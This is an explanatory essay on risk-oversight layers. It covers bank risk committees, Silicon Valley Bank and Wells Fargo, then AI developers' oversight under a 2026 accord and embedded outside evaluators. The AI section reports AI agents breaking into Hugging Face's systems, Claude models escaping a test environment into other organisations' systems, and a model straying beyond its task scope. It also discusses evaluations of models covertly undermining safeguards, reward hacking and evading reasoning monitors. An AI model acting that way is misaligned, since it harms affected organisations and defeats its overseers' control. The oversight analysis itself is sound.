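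### One breach, from the trading desk to the board

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, has more detailed standards for what should happen when someone exceeds a limit. These guidelines, adopted in 2014 and known as the heightened standards, apply to the bank itself, while Regulation YY applies to its parent company. The OCC summarizes them in Federal Register (2025).

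Suppose a bank lets its bond desk hold positions that would lose at most $20 million on a bad day. Interest rates then jump, and the loss estimated by the bank's model rises to $26 million, even though the desk hasn't bought anything.

1. The limit comes from decisions at the top. The board or its risk committee has approved a statement of how much risk the bank will accept, and the chief risk officer oversees the limits that put it into practice.
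2. Risk staff who don't work for the desk record the breach on Tuesday evening and tell the head of the desk.
3. The head of the desk can sell bonds to get back under $20 million or ask for a higher limit. Selling straight after a fall in prices means taking a loss, so the request is tempting.
4. Risk staff decide how serious the breach is. The bank's procedures specify whom they must tell, when, and what the message must contain. They also cover when to inform the OCC.
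5. If the breach is material, the chief risk officer takes it to the chief executive and the risk committee. A smaller one may reach the committee only as a line in the next quarterly report.
6. The committee asks why the desk was so close to its limit and whether managers have dealt with the breach. It can insist that the limit stay where it is, and its records must include the decision.

If a trader exceeds a risk limit and risk staff classify the breach as minor, the directors probably won't hear of it promptly. Risk staff who work with the traders every day may be inclined to classify breaches this way, as Arndorfer and Minto also noticed. Raising the limit is more dangerous, because the same position then complies even though it is just as risky. After a few increases, the quarterly report may show no breaches. A committee should therefore look at how often managers have raised limits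 as well as how often traders have exceeded them, a record that would have been alarming at Lehman.

Directors also need to know whether anyone acted on the breaches. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion in 2021 on dealings with one rich family's investment office, even though its American business had a risk committee, as the Federal Reserve's rules required. The Federal Reserve later identified several unsafe practices at the bank, including a failure to remedy breaches of its own risk rules.

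The Federal Reserve imposed penalties for this in July 2023, after the Swiss authorities had arranged for UBS to rescue Credit Suisse, so UBS's shareholders paid. The Federal Reserve took no action against individual directors. By Wishnick's count, it has brought cases involving committee oversight of financial risk against only three institutions: UBS, Citigroup and Deutsche Bank. In his view, the orders against Citigroup and Deutsche Bank dealt mostly with procedure. He suggests more cases against individual board members but acknowledges that they might make directors harder to recruit and hinder the flow of information. Limiting such cases to directors who knew about repeated breaches and did nothing would reduce both problems.

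### The OCC's proposal to release most banks

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. The standards would then cover eight banks in five banking groups, down from 38 banks in 31 groups. The proposal was open for comment until 2 March 2026.

The heightened standards are guidelines, but they have legal force. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the OCC can take informal action against a bank that ignores them and then, if the bank still does not comply, issue a public enforcement order.

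The OCC now calls its own standards extremely prescriptive. It argues that boards could spend less time satisfying them and more time understanding the bank's largest risks, and that examiners should look at likely losses before policies and paperwork. Wishnick also thinks supervisors have paid too much attention to procedure, but he wants regulators to give boards a clearer duty to keep the bank safe. The OCC would instead let most banks design their own arrangements, while still expecting them to be sound.

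If the proposal were adopted, Regulation YY would still require the parent companies to have risk committees. The more important loss would be the procedure for telling the regulator about breached limits, which has no equivalent in Regulation YY's committee rules. Without it, the OCC might learn of a breach only if its examiners found it or the bank chose to report it. The OCC could keep that procedure and drop most of the rest, which would save banks much of the work. It asks in the proposal whether some standards should still apply to the smaller banks.

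The OCC also asks whether to withdraw the standards altogether, and whether to revise the one on "credible challenge", under which directors should question managers and oppose them when necessary. It also asks whether boards should be able to rely on risk assessments by front-line business units, as well as those by risk staff and auditors. Allowing this would be a mistake, because directors could then judge a trading desk's risks from the desk's own assessment.

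The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. In 2016 it issued separate guidelines on how banks should plan to recover from a crisis, which applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and lowered it to $100 billion in October 2024 (OCC, 2026). Several American banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, had failed the year before the threshold was lowered.

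### Whether strong risk functions reduce losses

The most detailed evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli, whose study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. Their 72 banks held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. They gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk function, based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
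- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

The measure of risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The typical fall was 4.7%. The table shows how much this measure differed for a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth.

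| Comparison | Difference in the average fall on the worst days |
|---|---|
| Banks with higher scores in 2005–2006, during the crisis years 2007–2008 | 10.6% smaller |
| Banks with higher scores the year before, 1995–2010 | 5.4% smaller |
| The same bank after its own score had risen, 1995–2010 | 13.2% smaller |

The last figure would reduce a typical fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful difference but not enough to save a bank in serious trouble. Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during it. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted more fully for bank size.

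These results don't establish that strong risk officers prevented losses. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more authority, which would exaggerate the officer's effect. The effect could also be understated, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of strong controls. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this too, with higher scores at banks that had bigger derivatives businesses and at banks whose chief executives gained more from a volatile share price.

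Events after the 1998 Russian financial crisis fit the first explanation better. Banks that did worst in that crisis had lower scores in the following years and did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, who found that the institutions hit hardest in 1998 were again among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008. Some banks evidently keep their appetite for risk even after a bad year.

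Comparing each bank with itself over time, as in the last row of the table, removes the effect of a culture that stays the same, but not all of the effect of a change in attitude. A board frightened by a recent loss may sell risky assets and promote its risk officer in the same month, and the officer would then seem to have caused the fall in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledge the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

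The study supports having strong risk officers more than it supports the legal requirement for risk committees. Four of the six parts of the score concern the chief risk officer, and two concern the board's committee. The banks also chose these arrangements themselves, and a bank that willingly appoints a powerful risk officer may listen to that officer more than one that does so because a regulator requires it.

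A chief risk officer's standing may matter more than whether the post exists. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one cannot explain why some banks did better than others that year. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of them. Regulation YY requires the post and gives the officer access to the committee, but it cannot make the chief executive and directors take the officer's warnings seriously.

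## Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo: when the required committee was not enough

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, more than double the earlier number, according to Banking Dive, and more than four times the minimum under the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY. The bank still failed on 10 March 2023, largely because of a danger that staff had reported to the committee. At Wells Fargo, a much larger bank, employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve responded by barring the whole bank from growing, which made delay expensive for its shareholders.

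### Safe bonds and nervous depositors

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Start-ups were raising money from investors faster than they could spend it, and they left the cash at the bank. The bank put much of it into US Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities, many with more than five years to run. The bank was almost certain to be repaid. But once new bonds pay 4.5% a year, a bond that pays 1.5% and has ten years left loses about a quarter of its value.

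Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrealised losses on the bank's bonds at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 and $17.7 billion a year later. Of the later figure, $15.2 billion was on bonds that the bank meant to keep until they matured, so its accounts did not subtract those losses from its capital of $15.5 billion. The bank could recover the money by keeping those bonds to maturity, but only if depositors did not withdraw so much that it had to sell them early.

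Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had little reason to stay, because deposit insurance did not cover about 94% of their money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, together about 85% of all deposits. California's bank regulator closed the bank, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

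### What the risk committee knew

The bank measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. The first was to estimate how a change in rates would affect its interest income, usually over the next year. The second was to calculate its economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything the bank owned minus the present value of everything it owed. The second measure shows the danger of long-dated bonds better because it includes losses that will not reduce income for years.

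The board's formal statement of how much risk it would accept set a limit only for income. The test for that limit assumed only a gradual fall in interest rates of one percentage point, although the bonds would lose value if rates rose. The bank had separate limits on economic value, which it breached on and off from 2017. Staff reported the breaches to the risk committee, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, found no evidence that the full board knew. Under the *SVB Financial Group's Risk Committee Charter (2022)*, the committee had to oversee compliance with the board's statement. Because the statement left out the economic value limits, a director could have checked the bank's compliance with all of it without learning of the breaches.

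The committee had seven members by 2023, including the chairs of the board and of its other committees, according to Fortune (2023). They were senior directors but not experts in this kind of risk. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and the state regulator wrote to the directors on 31 May 2022 that the board lacked members with relevant experience at large institutions. This is hard to reconcile with Regulation YY's experience requirement.

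According to the same letter, the committee did not use the powers it had. It could hire and dismiss the chief risk officer, but it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge that officer's work and had never met the officer without other managers present. The reports it received were limited and inconsistent, and the directors did not press for better ones. Meeting 18 times a year could not make up for this, since extra meetings would have brought more of the same reports from the same managers.

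### Eight months without a chief risk officer

The chief executive told supervisors in February 2022 that he intended to replace the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta. Both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. She stepped down on 29 April and moved to a non-executive role that included helping to find her successor, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Until the search ended in December, a group of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, ran the risk function.

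Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of Regulation YY, but decided not to because the bank was actively looking for someone. Their decision was understandable, since a hurried appointment might have produced another officer without the right experience. But the post was vacant for most of the period in which rates rose and the bank's losses grew. Supervisors could have treated the vacancy as a reason to restrict the bank's risks until it hired someone qualified.

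### One warning, from the model to the supervisors

The reports of breached limits on economic value went through nearly every layer of oversight that the bank had.

1. The bank's model estimated how far its economic value would fall if rates rose by one percentage point. For most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022, the answer exceeded the limits.
2. The risk staff who should have challenged the bank's treasurers mostly collaborated with them. From December 2020 internal auditors reported wrong data and poor controls in the interest-rate models, but they lacked the standing to get the faults corrected.
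3. The breaches reached the risk committee. The directors did not make managers reduce the risk, and the warning apparently went no further inside the bank.
4. In April 2022 managers changed an assumption in the model, and the reported risk fell. The bank still held the same bonds.
5. Federal Reserve examiners could see the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. In 2020 an examiner proposed a written advisory about the bank's failure to escalate and correct them. Supervisors raised problems with interest-rate risk only in advisories and conversation, and did not issue a formal finding that the bank had to act on.
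6. The supervisors considered a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023. In November 2022 they did issue a finding, because the model had predicted rising income while income was falling. Four months later the bank was gone.

The change in the fourth step concerned how long customers would leave their money in the bank. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, funded by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity, and its limit allows the equity to fall by no more than 25% if rates rise by one percentage point. That rise would cut the value of the bonds by about $6 billion. It would also make the deposits more valuable to the bank, because it could keep using cheap money while its rivals paid more.

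If depositors stay for two years on average, that advantage is worth about $1.8 billion. Equity then falls by $4.2 billion, or 42%, and the bank is far over its limit. If analysts assume that depositors will stay for five years, the advantage grows to $4.5 billion, equity falls by only 15%, and the bank is within its limit.

Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the assumption unsubstantiated, because most of the deposits were recent and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise. Between March and July 2022, the bank also removed all its hedges, which would have protected its income against rising rates, because managers were more worried about rates falling. The new assumption therefore brought the bank back within its limits only briefly.

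Managers did something similar that autumn with a test of whether the bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August, the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the amount the bank needed by about $13 billion.

When Lehman Brothers raised its risk limits, directors could at least question the higher number. A changed assumption is harder to notice because the limit stays the same and the reported risk falls. A risk committee could guard against this by asking for results under both the old and new assumptions whenever a change brings the bank back within a limit.

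### Thirty-one findings and no enforcement order

Supervisors had also found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. In March 2019 examiners wrote that "significant efforts are still needed" on risk management, but they kept rating the bank's management satisfactory.

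A larger team took over in 2021, and by November it had found basic weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals. The team considered lowering the bank's ratings, but the previous team had issued good ones only months before, and the new team wanted more evidence. Federal Reserve staff in Washington let it delay the decision. The team downgraded the bank in August 2022, in a letter telling it that its deficiencies "are not correctable in the normal course of business" (Federal Reserve, 2023).

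The supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They were also too lenient about the failed withdrawal test. From July 2022, Regulation YY required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to pass it. Managers called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank had assets but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly, and supervisors accepted the description. The reviewers later concluded that the shortfall was a violation and that the bank should have had to correct it immediately.

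As at Davis-Besse, a good rating led to less scrutiny. Supervisors concentrated on areas with poor ratings or known problems. They had rated the bank's handling of interest-rate risk satisfactory for years without examining it in depth.

### Who failed worse, the board or the supervisors?

There is a good case for blaming the supervisors more. They saw the breaches in three successive examinations, they could compel the bank to act, and the public relies on them because directors answer to shareholders. The bank's executives earned bonuses based on short-term earnings and returns on equity, with no measure of risk. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its review that the aims of boards and managers "are not perfectly aligned with those of the public". If supervision is meant to correct for that, supervisors should be prepared for a reckless board.

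People who agree that the supervisors failed still disagree about why. The reviewers partly blamed changes in law and policy from 2018 onwards. They estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to address the shortfall. Staff also told them of pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though no formal policy required this. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the banking blogger bankregblog found these conclusions about supervisors the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. The American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes the emphasis on the 2018 changes and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases.

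Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank first, calling the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" in his covering letter to the review (Federal Reserve, 2023). The bank, not its supervisors, chose its bonds and removed its hedges. The risk committee received reports of the breaches, and after the letter of May 2022 every director knew that supervisors considered the risk programme ineffective. Sodali, a governance consultancy, argues that good banks should not rely on supervisors to manage their risks.

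Barr's agency, the Federal Reserve, had an obvious interest in blaming the bank first. Its own staff wrote the review in less than seven weeks, although according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), none of them had directly supervised the bank. But they criticised their colleagues harshly, and the inspector general also blamed the bank's managers and directors before criticising the supervisors.

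The directors deserve more of the blame, because they had the information first and needed nobody's permission to act on it. But the supervisors missed the better opportunity to protect the public. If they had examined interest-rate risk thoroughly at the start of 2022, the unrealised losses would still have been close to $1.6 billion and the bank would still have had its hedges. A forceful order then would have cost shareholders some profit. The bank failed before the examination planned for 2023 could take place.

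### Wells Fargo and the cap on growth

In 2016 it became public that Wells Fargo branch employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened bank and credit card accounts in customers' names without their consent. Loyola University Chicago's *Unprecedented Federal Reserve Decision Foreshadows New Compliance Expectations for U.S. Banks* (2018) reports that they opened millions of these accounts and that the bank collected fees on them. Wells Fargo was far above the size at which Regulation YY requires a risk committee, and the OCC had already issued orders against it, as JD Supra points out.

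On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve went further and barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it had sufficiently improved its governance and controls (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). Central Banking's *Fed imposes growth cap after ‘consumer abuses’ at Wells Fargo* puts those assets at about $1.9 trillion. Regulators typically restrict growth only at troubled institutions, according to Bank Director's *Fed Raises Red Flag in Wells Action* (2018), but this restriction was a response to poor oversight.

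Within 60 days, the board had to submit a plan for overseeing the company more effectively, and the company had to submit one for managing compliance and operational risk. Once the Federal Reserve approved the plans, Wells Fargo had to hire independent third parties to confirm by 30 September 2018 that it had adopted and carried them out. These reviewers had a narrower task than Little Harbor had at Millstone. A reviewer can confirm that directors receive a new monthly report without finding out whether any of them would challenge the chief executive over it.

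The Federal Reserve also published letters of reprimand to the former chief executive and the former lead independent director, and a third letter criticised the current board's past performance. On the same day as the order, the Federal Reserve announced that four directors would leave by the end of the year, although the order itself did not require those departures, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

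### Why a growth cap gets directors' attention

Suppose a bank with $1.9 trillion of assets would normally grow by 4% a year and earn a profit of 1% on its assets. A cap on its assets would cost it about $0.8 billion of profit in the first year, $1.6 billion in the second and $2.4 billion in the third. Unlike a one-time fine, a cap costs more each year until the regulator is satisfied.

The shareholders bear that cost, and they elect the directors. Committee rules don't change what shareholders want, but a growth cap gives even those who would otherwise tolerate weak controls a reason to want better ones, because the bank must improve its controls to get permission to grow again. The nuclear regulator had similar leverage at Millstone, where the company needed approval to restart its reactors.

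The threat is also believable because a capped bank can keep serving its existing customers. A cap is the kind of intermediate sanction that HHS-OIG lacks in its agreements with drug companies. The main drawback of a cap is that it restricts the whole bank, so some borrowers may be refused loans because of misconduct in a department they never dealt with.

It is harder to say how much of the change at Wells Fargo the cap caused. The bank had elected six independent directors in 2017, before the order, and three of the directors it planned to replace in 2018 were retiring anyway, according to ThinkAdvisor (2018). Timothy Sloan, the chief executive, said the order concerned old problems on which the bank had already made "significant progress". Public anger had evidently pushed the bank to start rebuilding its board. The cap gave the new directors a reason to keep making changes after the anger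 faded, and a deadline for producing a plan.

### The same criticism with different consequences

The Federal Reserve faulted both boards for much the same problem, risk management that did not match the bank's size and complexity.

| | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Wells Fargo, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| How the Federal Reserve told the board | Confidential letter | Public order and letters of reprimand |
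| Immediate cost to shareholders | None | No growth in total assets |
| Who checked the repairs | The bank's own internal auditors, then supervisors | Independent third parties, then the Federal Reserve |
| What the bank needed permission for | Nothing new | Growing again |

Silicon Valley Bank's directors could treat their letter as a compliance exercise, which is how the reviewers found the bank often handled supervisory findings. Shareholders could not object because the letter was confidential. Supervisors have good reason to keep such criticism private, since publishing a bank's weaknesses can start a run. Publicity was much safer at Wells Fargo because its misconduct did not put depositors' money in doubt. When supervisors have to keep their criticism secret, they need some other way to ensure that ignoring it has consequences.

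A growth cap could have done that at Silicon Valley Bank, but probably not in 2022. Its deposits began to shrink that spring, and a cap has little effect on a bank that is losing customers. Supervisors would have needed to impose it in 2020 or 2021, when deposits were growing quickly and managers were buying the long-dated bonds that later lost so much value. A director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, but a cap would have required the bank to improve its controls before it could grow any further. However, supervisors would have had to impose it while the bank was reporting record earnings and they still rated its management satisfactory.

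## Oversight layers at AI developers under the 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies voluntarily promised several layers of safety oversight for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed for their companies. Elon Musk signed for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

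The accord followed a summer of security incidents involving some of these companies' AI systems. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems.

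### Four layers and no penalties

Each company promised to:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, including for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
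4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all these groups and ensure that the problems are fixed.

The accord's oversight structure is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor and a board committee added, so large companies already know how to set it up. But the text is only about a page long and leaves out most of what would make the layers effective. The National Law Review notes that companies face no penalty for breaking their promises and that no federal agency supervises them. The accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence test or audit methods, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could hire a sympathetic consultant for a week, keep the report private and still claim to have met its commitments.

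The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the firms under review will write the rules their reviewers follow. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

A public promise can still have some effect without a court to enforce it. OpenAI linked the group of outside assessors it announced in November to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may have had little influence on that decision, though, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators more than two weeks before the signing.

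### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already had a committee that fits the fourth layer, the Safety and Security Committee, which the company itself created in 2024. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, one of the terms was that the committee could require safeguards on a model, up to halting its release. On paper, this gives it more power than a nuclear review board or a data monitoring committee.

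The oversight body is also less beholden to shareholders than a bank's risk committee because it sits at the nonprofit, whose directors are supposed to serve its mission. But they need the company to survive and pay for its research, so they still face commercial pressure.

The committee gained an outspoken member in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), joined the foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Although the FDA might call such firm views an intellectual conflict of interest in a member of a data monitoring committee, a committee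 that oversees a company's managers is at greater risk from members who find it hard to disagree with them. Christiano had publicly disagreed with OpenAI's managers before his first meeting.

Like the other bodies, the committee presumably gets most of its information from the company's staff. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, will give it a second source. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. If OpenAI's executives don't settle disputes over access or redactions, Transluce can take them to the committee, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The review board at Davis-Besse would have benefited from a similar arrangement with the plant's quality assurance staff.

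If managers ignored a decision by the committee, the committee would need support from the rest of the foundation's board, and perhaps from Delaware's attorney general. No publicly known case exists of managers doing this, or of the committee stopping a release that managers wanted. ITPro reported that OpenAI held back a new version of its Astra model because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The committee may have influenced that decision, or managers may have made it on their own.

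Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way. The committee could publish a short record of each major release, with the date of its review and any conditions it set, without revealing how the model works. The RECOVERY trial's investigators published their monitoring committee's recommendations in much this way.

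### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later repeated the accusation on X without giving further evidence.

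The three replied the following week in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups with safety duties at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their accounts of what happened are quite different from one another:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was still writing its policies on the subject. He tried to follow them as they stood.
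- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He believed that senior people at OpenAI supported this, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

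The three also deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The two sides may agree on much of what happened. If OpenAI's written procedures were stricter than its everyday practice, the researchers could have broken the procedures while doing what everyone around them did. The company may also have evidence it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or its former employees' private affairs.

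Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they also affect other employees. Korbak and colleagues argue that if ordinary conduct can become grounds for dismissal within a month, everyone left at the company has to guess what is allowed. An engineer who isn't sure will probably tell an outside evaluator less. When disciplinary action caused similar fears at Millstone, Little Harbor investigated the action independently.

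The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The last request would take the company very little effort. The committee could also commission an independent review of the dismissals, as Little Harbor's example suggests. It is not publicly known how the committee responded to the letter.

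### Anthropic and METR

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring independent evaluators inside. Altman called giving them "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give METR such access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

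Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest tier. The update also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic looks for expertise and independence in an evaluator, and independence rules out holding shares in the company under review.

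Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently at the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners and they work for an agency that can order it to change, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Even with those powers, examiners failed to act in time at Silicon Valley Bank, so an evaluator that lacks them depends even more on publicity.

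METR published its first report under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The report examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and opens with a summary of Anthropic's redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

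There is a legitimate reason for the redactions, since a report that showed competitors how to speed up their research could increase the risk it was meant to assess. But the redactions left readers with conclusions they could not check. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to examine it themselves.

The terms also seem broader than those Anthropic had announced. CNA described limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any information in the November report that was not already public. The November assessment may have come under a separate agreement, but a right that broad still allows a company to remove nearly all the evidence from a report about its internal work.

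METR's best protection was its right to disclose that Anthropic had kept material out of the report, and whether the findings depended on that material. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if the omissions were undisclosed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It calls the outside evaluators who work inside the company "embedded assessors". In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes at length, OpenAI promises them access to resources such as model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

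| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; a second, broader assessment is not yet settled |
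| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. It can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so it makes sense to examine OpenAI's largest run closely. However, METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

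Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the problem of a model undermining its own safeguards into four questions: whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the model, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. If readers would not notice, finding no cases during staff use is much less reassuring, because the model could have undermined its safeguards without leaving a readable trace.

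OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. It can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to check from outside, because embarrassing information about a model is often commercially sensitive too.

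Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research normally charges a market rate for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and bars Apollo employees from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

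Goodfire's position is more awkward because its client is also a possible buyer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to thezvi. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but the arrangement is still odd for an independent assessor. Goodfire's project also looks more like technical help than oversight, since its findings go mainly to the researchers whose models it studies. OpenAI may well need that help, but the project should not count towards the outside audit promised in the accord.

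### How an employee's remark could reach a public report

Staff interviews matter because employees can point an assessor to problems missing from the documents. Apollo's terms illustrate how widely such information can be shared.

Suppose an engineer knows that a system for monitoring models inside OpenAI stopped working for three weeks, and that nobody has told Apollo.

1. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If the engineer is not on the list and approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.
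2. Suppose OpenAI allows the conversation and the engineer describes the failure. Apollo still cannot publish anything based on it unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation, a statement confirming the point, or Apollo establishes it independently.
3. Apollo might find the gap in the monitoring records, if those records fall within its agreed access. It could then report the failure on its own evidence.
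4. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
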